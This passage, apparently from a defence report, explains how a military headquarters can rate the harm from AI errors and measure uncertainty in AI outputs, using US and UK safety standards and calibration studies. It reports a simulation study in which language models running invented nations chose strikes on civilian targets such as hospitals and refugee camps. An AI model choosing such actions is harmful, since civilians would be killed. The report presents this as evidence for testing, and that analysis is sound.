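| Low | Lost time or money that the unit can absorb |
| Medium | An injury that heals, damaged equipment, or work that several people must redo |
| High | Death or permanent injury of a few people, or failure of a single mission |
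| Very high | Death of many people, or failure of a whole operation |

The grade depends on how heavily staff rely on the output, how severe the harm could be, and how many people it could affect. The grade can be lowered by one step, but only if staff would both notice the error and be able to undo it. An error discovered after a strike does not qualify because it is too late to undo, and neither does an error that staff could easily fix but would never notice.

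When raters judge whether anyone would notice an error, they should ignore any check the unit plans to add and assume the next user acts on the output as it stands. Otherwise the planned check would lower the rating used to decide how strong that check must be.

### The American safety standard

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, already gives engineers an official severity scale for military equipment. It sets out how American programmes should find hazards and reduce their risk, and it sorts possible *mishaps*, events that cause unintended harm, into four severity categories.

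| Severity category | What the mishap could cause |
|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million |
| 3. Marginal | An injury or illness that costs at least one working day, reversible moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million |
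| 4. Negligible | A lesser injury or illness, minimal environmental damage, or a loss below $100,000 |

The categories suit equipment failures, such as a faulty brake, better than errors in information, such as a faulty briefing. One death and a thousand deaths get the same grade. Whether harm can be reversed affects the grade only for environmental damage, and there is no separate grade for losing a battle.

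The 2012 edition also contained little about harm to civilians in military operations. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes a September 2023 amendment, Change 1, that added a definition of civilian harm and an instruction for programmes to consider requirements for reducing it. None of the changes Hales lists altered the severity categories. The catalogue entry for the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists Change 1 as the most current version. According to DeLuca, a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard by 2024, and a new edition, 882F, would follow if the department approved it. 882F does not appear to be in print yet.

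For most hazards, the standard combines severity with probability. It takes a different approach to software because programmes cannot work out the probability that a single software function will fail from historical data, as they can with hardware. They look instead at how much control the software has, and choose one of five categories:

1. *Autonomous.* The software controls potentially hazardous equipment, and nothing is sure to detect a fault and step in before a mishap.
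2. *Semi-autonomous.* The software controls such equipment but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to step in. This category also covers displays that require an operator to take a set action at once.
3. *Redundant fault tolerant.* The software issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions. Several independent backups guard against each hazard.
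4. *Influential.* The software supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but the operator does not have to act to avoid a mishap.
5. *No safety impact.* The software controls nothing hazardous and supplies no information that matters for safety.

The control categories therefore account for whether someone can notice an error in time, which the severity scale leaves out. A table then combines severity and control into a *software criticality index*, where software rated 1 needs the most scrutiny.

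| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Index 5 requires no safety work. At index 4, the programme must run tests aimed specifically at safety. Index 3 requires deeper tests and an analysis of the software's requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code. If a programme skips the work for index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high, and its manager must either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting that risk. The table sets the minimum work needed to assess risk, and the US Department of Defense stresses that it is not itself a risk assessment.

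Marking possible launchers shows how the table works and where it is hard to apply. The column is easy to choose, since a wrong mark can lead to a death. Choosing the row is harder because the software only informs people, which suggests "influential" and an index of 3, but that category covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard elsewhere reserves for marginal and negligible harm. Information that could get somebody killed is "safety-critical", which points to row 3 and an index of 2, provided that the system has several independent backups. A unit whose only backup is one analyst does not clearly meet that condition, so it could take the more cautious option of row 2, where the index is 1.

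So the same software can get an index of 1, 2 or 3, depending largely on what counts as a backup. The extra scrutiny may also be of limited use, because reading an image classifier's code reveals little about which lorries it will mistake for launchers. Green, speaking in a personal capacity in 2023, noted that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. The standard's most useful idea for a headquarters is that software which only informs people can still need scrutiny when lives depend on the information.

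### The British approval ladder

British policy links a risk rating to who must approve the use of AI. JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires an overall risk rating for every AI use case within its scope. This rating combines the impact of a risk with its likelihood, so it is broader than a rating of harm alone.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*, from a September 2024 meeting, describe a two-stage toolkit. Stage 1 is a quick triage in which a team makes an initial assessment of benefits, ethical risks and possible safeguards. If any ethical risk scores medium or higher, the team goes on to Stage 2 and consults specialists and the people affected. High and very high risks need more senior approval, with support from ethics experts.

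The full toolkit is not public, but AI Knowledge Tree's *The UK's AI Principles*, a training page produced with the ministry's research laboratory, reproduces the five opening questions. They ask:

- what the team wants to achieve, and which human decisions the AI would replace, support or inform
- why the team wants to use AI rather than something else
- who might be affected, and how
- where people would use the system, and under what time pressure
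- how it might fail, and with what consequences

The last question also covers the harm that might result from not using the AI. This matters for launchers, since an overloaded analyst working without software may miss more of them than the software would. The page also includes advice to start with the risks of the activity itself. Striking targets is dangerous even without AI, and a team that skips this step may attribute all of the danger to the software, or none of it.

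The rating determines who must approve the project:

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical | The ministry's Second Permanent Secretary, a top civil servant, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Severe | Apparently the same |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of Defence, such as the Investment Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, which may delegate the decision |

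These words do not match the toolkit's "medium", "high" and "very high". According to the minutes, the toolkit maps onto the approval levels, but no public document appears to give the conversion. A contractor or an allied headquarters should therefore ask what a "high" rating means before relying on it.

JSP 936 gives special attention to AI used in *kinetic effects* (physical force such as a missile strike) and in "novel and contentious applications". The policy tells teams to refer projects to the ministry's Defence AI and Autonomy Unit when the ethical risk warrants ownership at the top of the department. The wording leaves some doubt about whether teams must refer every kinetic use or only those with a high enough rating. If they must refer only the high-rated ones, a team that gives its targeting software a moderate rating could keep the decision within its own organisation.

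If severe harm is occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, the UK Ministry of Defence also requires the team to halt development or deployment safely until it can manage the risk.

### When a planned check lowers the rating

The level of approval depends on *residual risk*, which JSP 936 defines as the risk left if controls are "in place and working as intended". *Inherent risk* is the risk before accounting for safeguards. The difference matters most when the main safeguard is a person checking the output.

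Suppose the launcher software produces 100 wrong marks a year, and the team expects an analyst to catch 95 of them. Only five would reach the targeting cell, so the team rates the residual risk as moderate and its own organisation approves the project. A year later, the analyst is covering two desks and catches 60. The other 40 get through, eight times as many as the approver accepted. The rating is still moderate because the team based it on the check working as intended.

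The low rating, which depends on the check, may have helped to weaken it. A commander who is short of analysts will take them from the work that looks least risky, and the paperwork lists this tool as a moderate risk. The check can therefore lose analysts without anyone acting in bad faith.

A human check can make a wrongful strike less likely, but it doesn't reduce the number of people the strike kills if the analyst misses the error. A rating that combines impact and likelihood hides this difference, which is one reason to rate harm separately.

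MIL-STD-882E offers some protection against the problem. It requires programmes to record each hazard's initial risk as a fixed baseline, set a target risk, and confirm that their safeguards work. It also ranks types of safeguard by effectiveness, with removing the hazard through design first and signs, procedures, training and protective equipment last. For catastrophic and critical hazards, the US Department of Defense advises programmes to avoid relying on that last group alone. An analyst's check is probably closest to a procedure, so on this reading it should not be the only safeguard against a wrong mark leading to a missile strike.

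There is nevertheless a good case for the British approach. Almost any software near a weapon has a high inherent risk, so if approval depended on that, ministers would receive many projects with the same rating. Using residual risk lets them concentrate on projects that are still dangerous after the team has done its best to make them safe. It also gives teams more reason to build better safeguards, because doing so can lower their rating. And approvers need to judge the system as people will use it, with its safeguards in place. In decision-support software, it can be hard to separate those safeguards from the rest of the system.

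JSP 936 also requires senior leaders to keep evidence for their decisions about risk and risk management to continue throughout the life of the system, so a single optimistic form is not enough. A diligent review would presumably find the analyst with two desks.

These are good reasons to use residual risk when deciding who approves a project. They carry less weight when a headquarters is deciding how much checking a task needs, because residual risk depends on the check being decided. A headquarters can avoid this circularity by rating inherent risk first, using that rating to decide how strong the check must be, and then working out the residual risk. It should base the residual rating on the share of errors the check caught in tests, not the share it was planned to catch. The approver should see both ratings, because a risk that is moderate only if one tired analyst catches the errors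 is different from a risk that was moderate before any check.

### How a clerical task can lead to a strike

Raters have to consider how an output will be used. A daily intelligence summary, for example, might condense 200 reports into two pages. If the summary is only background reading, the worst credible result of an error is an embarrassing briefing and some wasted effort.

Suppose, however, that one of the 200 reports quotes a local resident who thinks he saw long military vehicles near a warehouse two days ago. The AI's summary states that launchers are at the warehouse. That sentence is short and clear, but it omits the source, the date and the resident's doubt.

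The commander reads the summary, which leaves out the word "might", and asks for a closer look. An imagery analyst, told to expect launchers, finds a long shape under a tarpaulin and reports a possible match. A targeting officer then builds a file that cites the summary and the image. The two seem to be independent evidence, but the analyst searched there, and expected launchers, only because of the resident's remark. If the commander approves a strike while the night shift is at work, many people could die because of that omission.

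Each step in this story is ordinary staff work, so the result passes the credibility test. Normal routine is also unlikely to expose the error in time, because the summary reads well and each new document appears to confirm it. The harm rating is very high, even though the AI never controlled a weapon or proposed a target.

JSP 936 also recognises that the harm depends on what happens next. It excludes common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot only "where the risk associated with the resulting material is low", so the policy covers the same tool when the material carries more risk. The UK Ministry of Defence also requires labels on products made with AI, and tells teams to consider failures that cascade from one system to another. A label would at least warn the targeting officer that the sentence about launchers might not match its source.

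A headquarters could also make the summary less dangerous before adding any check. If the targeting software required the original report as evidence instead of a summary, the officer would see the resident's remark with its doubts intact. This fits the American preference for changing the design over relying on procedures. But the commander would still have read the summary and might already have made up his mind.

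### Harm ratings for the five tasks

The ratings below are illustrative, like those for demand, and a unit should replace them with its own. They assume that the next user acts on the output without a planned check.

| Task | Worst credible result | Would the error show in time? | Harm rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-flight report, routine details | Wrong flying hours, which clerks must correct | Usually, when the totals don't match | Low |
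| Post-flight report, faults and sightings | An omitted fault leads to a crash | Perhaps not before the next flight | High |
| Daily intelligence summary, background only | A misleading briefing and wasted work | Sometimes | Medium |
| Daily intelligence summary, used in targeting | A strike on an occupied building | Unlikely | Very high |
| Marking possible launchers | A missed launcher fires on a crowded base | No, because nothing appears on the screen | Very high |
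| Proposing courses of action, one air strike | Loss of an aircrew, or a failed mission | Perhaps only in flight | High |
| Proposing courses of action, land campaign | Heavy losses and a failed operation | Some errors, but not a misjudged enemy | Very high |
| Nominating a target | A strike on the wrong building | Unlikely | Very high |

Three of the five tasks need two lines because the rating depends on what the output contains or where it goes. If a headquarters cannot keep the two uses apart, it should apply the higher rating to both. A summary written as background often ends up in an operational file because someone short of time used the most readily available document.

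The rating for launchers is based on the harm from missing one. Marking a lorry as a launcher by mistake might get its driver killed, which would be a high rating, but missing a launcher could kill far more people. A team that counted only false marks would therefore rate the task too low. The task scored only 3 out of 5 for cognitive demand, so a headquarters that sorted its work by difficulty alone would probably give it too little attention.

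Most tasks on a real headquarters' list would be less alarming. Travel claims, meeting notes and first drafts of routine letters would usually get a low rating.

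## Measuring how uncertain the AI's outputs are

After rating the harm, the headquarters still needs an error rate for each task. Many tools print a percentage beside every result, which seems to save the headquarters from measuring that rate itself.

### What a confidence score is

An image classifier gives a picture one number for each possible label, such as "launcher", "lorry" or "empty ground". A final step usually rescales these numbers to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the software displays the highest as its *confidence score*. The rescaling makes the score look like the probability that the label is right, but it would make any set of numbers look like probabilities.

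*The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) explains the problem to military readers by comparing a trained model to a curve drawn through known points. The curve is probably near the truth where the points are close together, but where they are far apart it can go almost anywhere and still gives a value. Similarly, a classifier trained on pictures of launchers in open desert will return a label and a score for a launcher in a snowy forest. The score may be high even though the training pictures contained nothing similar.

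They also note that no theory predicts how accurate a model will be on a given task. Developers find out by testing the model on examples they held back from training, and then assume that future inputs will resemble those examples. Better ways of estimating uncertainty, such as comparing the outputs of several models, need extra computing power and expertise, and are often missing from commercial systems.

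### Testing the scores

A system is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the outputs it scores at 80% are right. To test software that marks launchers in images, a unit can collect several hundred marks, ask analysts to check them against better images, and group them by score. The figures below are invented.

| Score | Marks | Average score | Real launchers | Share right |
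|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 100 | 55% | 41 | 41% |
| 60–69% | 100 | 65% | 52 | 52% |
| 70–79% | 100 | 75% | 60 | 60% |
| 80–89% | 100 | 85% | 71 | 71% |
| 90–99% | 100 | 95% | 88 | 88% |

This software is overconfident in every group. A common summary figure is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between score and accuracy, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (marks in group / all marks) × |average score − share right|

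The five gaps are 14, 13, 15, 14 and 7 percentage points, which average 12.6. The unit could correct for this by showing analysts the measured share instead of the raw score, for example 71% rather than 85%.

Calibration alone does not make scores useful. In this test, 312 of the 500 marks (about 62%) were right. Software that gave every mark a score of 62% would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help an analyst decide which image to open first. The scores in the table are too high but put the marks in a sensible order. A unit should therefore test whether the scores match how often the outputs are correct and, separately, whether outputs with higher scores are correct more often.

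### Why most launcher marks can be wrong

Suppose that a satellite covers an area in 10,000 image tiles, and 100 of them contain a launcher. The software detects 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags only 2% of the empty tiles. These sound like good figures, but most of the flags are false alarms:

- Launchers flagged: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- Empty tiles flagged: 0.02 × 9,900 = 198
- All flags: 95 + 198 = 293
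- Share of flags that are right: 95 / 293 = 32%

The false alarms outnumber the launchers because there are 99 times as many empty tiles as tiles with launchers. The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on this *base rate*, even when the software does not change.

| Launchers in 10,000 tiles | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
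| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | 200 | 5% |

Even an honest supplier's test can therefore mislead. Developers often test on equal numbers of pictures with and without the target, because real targets are scarce and the test needs enough of them. On such a test, about 98% of this software's flags would be correct. Scores calibrated on those pictures would be far too high for an area where one tile in a hundred has a launcher.

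Overall accuracy is no better as a guide. The software classifies 9,797 of the 10,000 tiles correctly, or 98%, but a program that labelled every tile empty would score 99% without finding a single launcher.

A flag that is right 32% of the time is still valuable. Before the software ran, each tile had a 1% chance of containing a launcher, so a flag makes a launcher about 32 times more likely. An analyst who opens only the 293 flagged tiles, instead of all 10,000, will find most of the launchers. The 32% figure would be alarming only if someone treated the flags as a list of targets.

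### The five missed launchers

The software also missed five launchers, and checking the flags will not reveal them because they are in the 9,707 tiles without a flag. An analyst who checked all 293 flags and correctly removed every lorry would still report 95 launchers instead of 100.

The analyst could check a random sample of the unflagged tiles. However, opening 300 of the 9,707 tiles gives only about a 15% chance of finding any of the 5 missed launchers, and an analyst who found none might conclude that the software had missed nothing. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the analyst would have to open almost 4,400 tiles, nearly half of the total.

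Sampling works much better for common errors. If the software had missed 500 launchers, the same 300 tiles would contain about 15 of them. To measure a low miss rate, a unit needs images in which it already knows where the launchers are, such as images of vehicles its own forces parked for the test.

### How many trials a claim needs

A tool that makes no errors in a test could still have a true error rate above zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of getting through 300 independent trials without an error would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A run of 300 trials without an error therefore supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. More generally, *n* trials without an error support a rate below about 3/*n* at the same confidence level.

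| Trials without an error | Error rate that the test supports |
|---|---|
| 30 | Below about 10% |
| 300 | Below about 1% |
| 3,000 | Below about 0.1% |

A single error in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%. Small tests also leave a wide range of plausible true rates when some outputs are wrong. For example, if the 97% viability figure from the third DASH sprint came from 33 plans, one of which failed, the true figure could plausibly be from 85% to 99%.

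Only tiles that contain launchers show whether the software misses them, so a claim that it misses fewer than 1% needs about 300 launchers. In ordinary imagery with one launcher per 100 tiles, that means about 30,000 tiles. Three hundred tiles from one satellite pass share the same light, weather and terrain, so they count as far fewer than 300 independent trials. If the developers correct the software after seeing its mistakes, they need new images for the next test.

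The claim holds only if the trials resemble operations. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency argues that testers should measure accuracy statistically against the variables of a particular mission. For launchers, those variables would include season, terrain, satellite angle and enemy camouflage.

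A unit also has to check whether an error rate applies to a single image or sentence, or to the whole item or summary, because small rates add up, as they did in the list of ten courses of action. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection system that is right on 95% of images but needs up to 30 images for one large item. If the errors are independent, an item that needs 30 images has a 78.5% chance of at least one mistake. On the same assumption, if each sentence of an intelligence summary has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 40-sentence summary has about a one-in-three chance of containing an error.

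### Language models and stated confidence

A classifier at least gives a score for a definite label, whereas a language model's answers sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a model that was given a story about a surgeon who is a boy's father and cannot operate on his own son. When asked how the surgeon is related to the boy, the model answered that the surgeon was his mother. That is the correct answer to a well-known riddle that the question resembles, so the model gave it, along with a fluent explanation. An intelligence report that resembles many earlier ones but differs in one important detail could cause a similar error.

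Users can ask the model to state how confident it is, as a percentage or in words such as "fairly sure". But the model generates this statement in the same way as the rest of its text, so a unit has to test it like any other score. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found that their average stated confidence was 88%, while 79% of their answers were correct. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on some easy ones.

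In one of their tests, where the difficulty was easy to control, each model had to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. Official life tables supplied the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. Models marketed for their reasoning had an average calibration error of about 4 percentage points, compared with 15 for ordinary chat models.

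ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known texts, and facts that the models had no way of knowing. They graded the stated confidence with the *Brier score*, the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 90% confidence costs 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who guessed among four options and admitted to a 25% chance each time would average 0.1875.

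Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with Brier scores of 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser, and one of the newest, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, came last at 0.367. ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the top two scores are equal to three decimal places, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The five models that did worse than the honest guesser are better evidence that a capable model can state its confidence badly. The only human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute for each question, scored 0.105, but one person is too few for a general comparison with people.

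The worst results come from much harder tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The model estimated its chance of solving each problem and then attempted it. After the researchers removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained. The model's average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved nine of them (10.3%).

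| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The stated probabilities were far too high, but they still helped distinguish solved problems from unsolved ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one would have the higher stated probability about 71% of the time, compared with 50% if the probabilities were random. A mathematician with time for only a few problems would do well to start with those given the highest probabilities.

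Ordinary staff work probably produces a smaller gap, because these were forecasts about unsolved problems rather than confidence in answers already given. The model also used its own estimates to choose the problems, which tends to select the ones it overrates. The evidence about the ranking is limited because there were only nine successes.

Stated confidence does not always help even with ranking answers by how likely they are to be correct. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study about judging an author's age, stated confidence was either unrelated or inversely related to correctness for five of six leading models. Average confidence also differed widely and consistently between models, so a high percentage revealed more about which model the user had asked than about the answer. The study cites research that traces overconfidence to training methods that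 reward a model for preferred answers, rather than methods that train it to imitate examples.

Small models, which a unit might run on a laptop without a network, may be worse still. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) give near-maximum confidence scores more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. The probabilities a model assigns to its words as it generates them are a better guide, but many commercial services don't show them to users.

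These results vary so much by model and task that a headquarters cannot adopt a published figure. It needs its own table comparing the model's stated confidence with its actual accuracy on each task. For a daily intelligence summary, analysts could ask the model how confident it is in each sentence, as a percentage, and then check each sentence against the source reports. Even well-calibrated percentages would not reveal omissions, because a report left out of the summary has no sentence to score.

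### Asking the same question several times

Another method ignores what the model says about its confidence and measures how much its answers vary. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two well-known versions. SelfCheckGPT generates several outputs and looks for sentences that the others contradict. *Semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups:

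H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here *p* is the share of answers in each group. Suppose an analyst asks the AI ten times how many vehicles were at a bridge, according to a report. If all ten answers are "twelve", however worded, the entropy is 0. If five are "twelve", three are "twenty" and two are "none", the entropy is about 1.5, and the analyst should check the report.

Semantic entropy catches errors that change from one attempt to the next but misses errors that the model repeats. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated 15 extra answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and called an error *self-consistent* if every answer had the same wrong meaning. On errors that varied, semantic entropy ranked right answers above wrong ones 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. On self-consistent errors, it did so 36% to 54% of the time, which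 is about chance or worse.

That failure follows almost directly from the definition, since a test for disagreement cannot detect errors that the model repeats consistently. More worryingly, larger models made fewer varying errors than smaller models but about as many self-consistent ones, so repeated sampling may become less useful as models improve. In a separate experiment with one small model, *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of the model's fabricated answers were identical in all ten attempts.

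A second model from another developer may help, because different models often repeat different mistakes. A second model consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where the first made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues improved detection by training a checker on the second model's internal data, which users of closed commercial models cannot usually obtain. A headquarters could still compare the two models' written answers, but this simpler method would need to be tested separately.

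No amount of sampling would correct a false source, since every model that summarises a mistaken report faithfully will repeat the mistake.

### Errors of law and judgement

So far, "error" has meant a false statement or a missed object. A proposed course of action can be accurate about fuel, distance and the enemy's position and still include an unlawful attack, so a headquarters has to test separately for unlawful proposals.

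Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, built a test of this kind with three general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. Each simulation placed six invented nations, all run by the same model, in an air crisis lasting 14 turns. On each turn, a nation could choose three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on *dual-use* targets, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and the military. An attack on a dual-use target may be lawful, depending on the target's military value and the expected harm to civilians.

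Each model ran 30 simulations, ten in each of three regional settings, making 90 in total.

| Model | Runs with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per run | Dual-use targets struck per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Gemini-2.5 chose about 27 strikes on civilian targets in 30 runs, an average of nearly one per run, but all of them occurred in five runs. A tester who tried three runs would have had a better than even chance of seeing none. A short test can easily miss errors that cluster like this, and the simple rule about 300 clean trials does not apply to individual decisions within one simulation.

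The models' choices also got worse later in a run. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use strike an estimated number of civilian casualties, based on three past attacks of the same type. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Testing a model with single questions will not show staff how it behaves ten exchanges into a long planning session.

The test is more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a real planning tool would suggest bombing a hospital. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and no human players faced the same choices for comparison. The three models are also old, and armed forces may use specially trained versions. Only the difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 in the number of civilian targets struck was statistically clear. A headquarters could still copy the method,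 using its own scenarios and a list of actions that its lawyers have classified in advance.

### Letting the system abstain

If the scores are at least useful for ranking, the software can use *selective prediction*, answering only when its score is above a threshold and passing the other cases to a person. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate on the cases the software answers, but it also leaves more cases for people to handle.

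In the invented calibration table, keeping only marks with a score of 80% or more raises accuracy from 62% to about 80%, because 159 of the remaining 200 marks are right. But the other 300 marks include 153 real launchers, almost half of those that the software found. Passing those marks to an analyst makes sense. If the software hides them instead, the list looks cleaner but the unit misses 153 launchers that the software had detected.

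*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and other researchers developed from the late 1990s, returns a set of possible labels instead of one. The set is larger when the picture is harder to classify. A basic version that aims to include the right label 90% of the time works as follows:

1. Collect 999 pictures with known labels that the developers did not use in training.
2. For each picture, calculate 1 minus the score that the classifier gave to the correct label. A high result means that the classifier did badly.
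3. Sort the results from lowest to highest and take the 900th. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new picture, keep every label with a score of at least 1 − 0.85, or 0.15.

If the scores for a new picture are 55% for a launcher, 30% for a crane lorry and 10% for a fuel tanker, the software returns the set "launcher or crane lorry". The analyst learns which alternative to rule out. Averaged over many new pictures, the set will contain the right label at least 90% of the time, even if the original scores are badly calibrated, although poor scores make the sets larger and less helpful.

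This *coverage guarantee* is an average over all pictures, so results on rare ones can be poor even when it holds. If only 1% of tiles contain a launcher, software that always answered "no launcher" would achieve 99% coverage. A unit looking for launchers should therefore set a separate threshold using pictures of launchers, which again requires enough examples. The method also needs a fixed list of labels and a right answer that somebody can establish, so it suits marking launchers much better than proposing courses of action.

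The guarantee holds only if the new pictures and the 999 old ones are statistically interchangeable, as if shuffled together and dealt out at random. A new season, a different camera or a move from desert to forest can break this condition. The calculation will not reveal the change, because the threshold still comes from the old pictures.

An enemy can break the condition on purpose. Suppose that launcher crews begin using a new kind of netting, and the software now detects 40 of the 100 launchers instead of 95. The number of flags drops from 293 to 238, which looks like an improvement, but the number of missed launchers rises from 5 to 60. Decoys cause false detections instead, because a convincing dummy launcher has the features that the software learned to recognise and is likely to receive a high score.

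A unit can reduce this risk by recalculating the threshold from recent, confirmed images and testing the software against its own side's camouflage and decoys. A different type of sensor may also help, since netting that fools a camera may not fool radar. None of these measures restores the guarantee, because the enemy can choose a new trick after the test.

### Passing the percentage on

Someone eventually has to tell the next user how likely the AI's output is to be right. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, has a rule for expressing probability in words. Its directive *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as ICD 203, requires analysts to choose their terms from one of two parallel lists.

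| Probability | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Analysts should choose the term based on the measured accuracy rather than the software's raw score. A raw score of 85% would count as "very likely", but marks with that score were right only 71% of the time in the invented test, which counts as "likely". If the analyst knows only that the software flagged a tile in the 10,000-tile example, the right term is "unlikely", because only 32% of the flags are correct.

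That word could lead a commander to ignore a one-in-three chance of a missile launcher. The directive does not prohibit analysts from adding the figure, and doing so would be sensible. How much checking a 32% chance needs also depends on the harm an error could do.

In American intelligence reports, *high*, *moderate* or *low confidence* describes the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement, while words such as "likely" describe the chance that an event will happen. ODNI prohibits analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Someone who copies "confidence: 85%" from a screen into a report may lead readers to mistake a classifier's score for an analyst's opinion of the evidence.

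Even specialists confuse likelihood with confidence. A National Intelligence University paper (2024), based on information up to April 2019, found that the 2007 version of ICD 203 left confidence levels undefined, so agencies developed their own criteria. Changes in 2015 did not end the confusion. Using numbers has also been difficult. A historical CIA article describes how the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976. According to the National Intelligence University, the agency added letters to show confidence in the sources and later dropped the pilot.

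ICD 203 also requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods and to explain what causes the uncertainty. For AI output, that should include how the unit tested the tool and whether the test conditions matched the present ones. A later ODNI standard covers how intelligence officers should cite AI services, including classification models and generative AI (MeriTalk, *ODNI unveils new open source data AI services guidelines*). According to Federal News Network, the standard applies to publicly and commercially available information, so it may not cover a tool that reads a headquarters' own classified imagery. Harvard's Belfer Center (2024) has called for an update to ICD 203 to clarify who owns an analysis when AI contributes to it.

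For a flagged tile that nobody has examined, an analyst might write: "The object is unlikely to be a launcher (about 32%). This estimate comes from tests on similar desert images last month, in which 95 of 293 flags were correct. No analyst has checked this image." A report on the whole area should add that the software missed 5 of the 100 launchers in the same tests, because readers would otherwise assume that the unflagged tiles contain no launchers.

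## Human approval that military rules already require

Some rules reserve a decision for a person however accurate the software is, so a headquarters may not be able to check fewer of a task's outputs even after measuring a low error rate. If a force's rules of engagement require an officer to approve every target, an officer must approve each one whether the tool's nominations are right 99.9% of the time or half the time. A headquarters should find these rules before it assigns levels of checking, and treat them as a minimum that no rating or test result can lower.

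Most military rules on AI cover how a system is approved before anyone uses it. Far fewer require a person to approve each output. For example, software that marks launchers can be fully approved for use even if no rule determines who looks at the marks.

The rules also differ in how binding they are. The law of armed conflict binds every commander. Within the US Department of Defense, a directive or an instruction is an order to everyone it covers. Commanders must follow joint doctrine, the shared guidance for American operations, unless exceptional circumstances justify departing from it. A memorandum may contain an order or only encouragement, and a spokesperson's statement creates no duty.

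### Directive 3000.09

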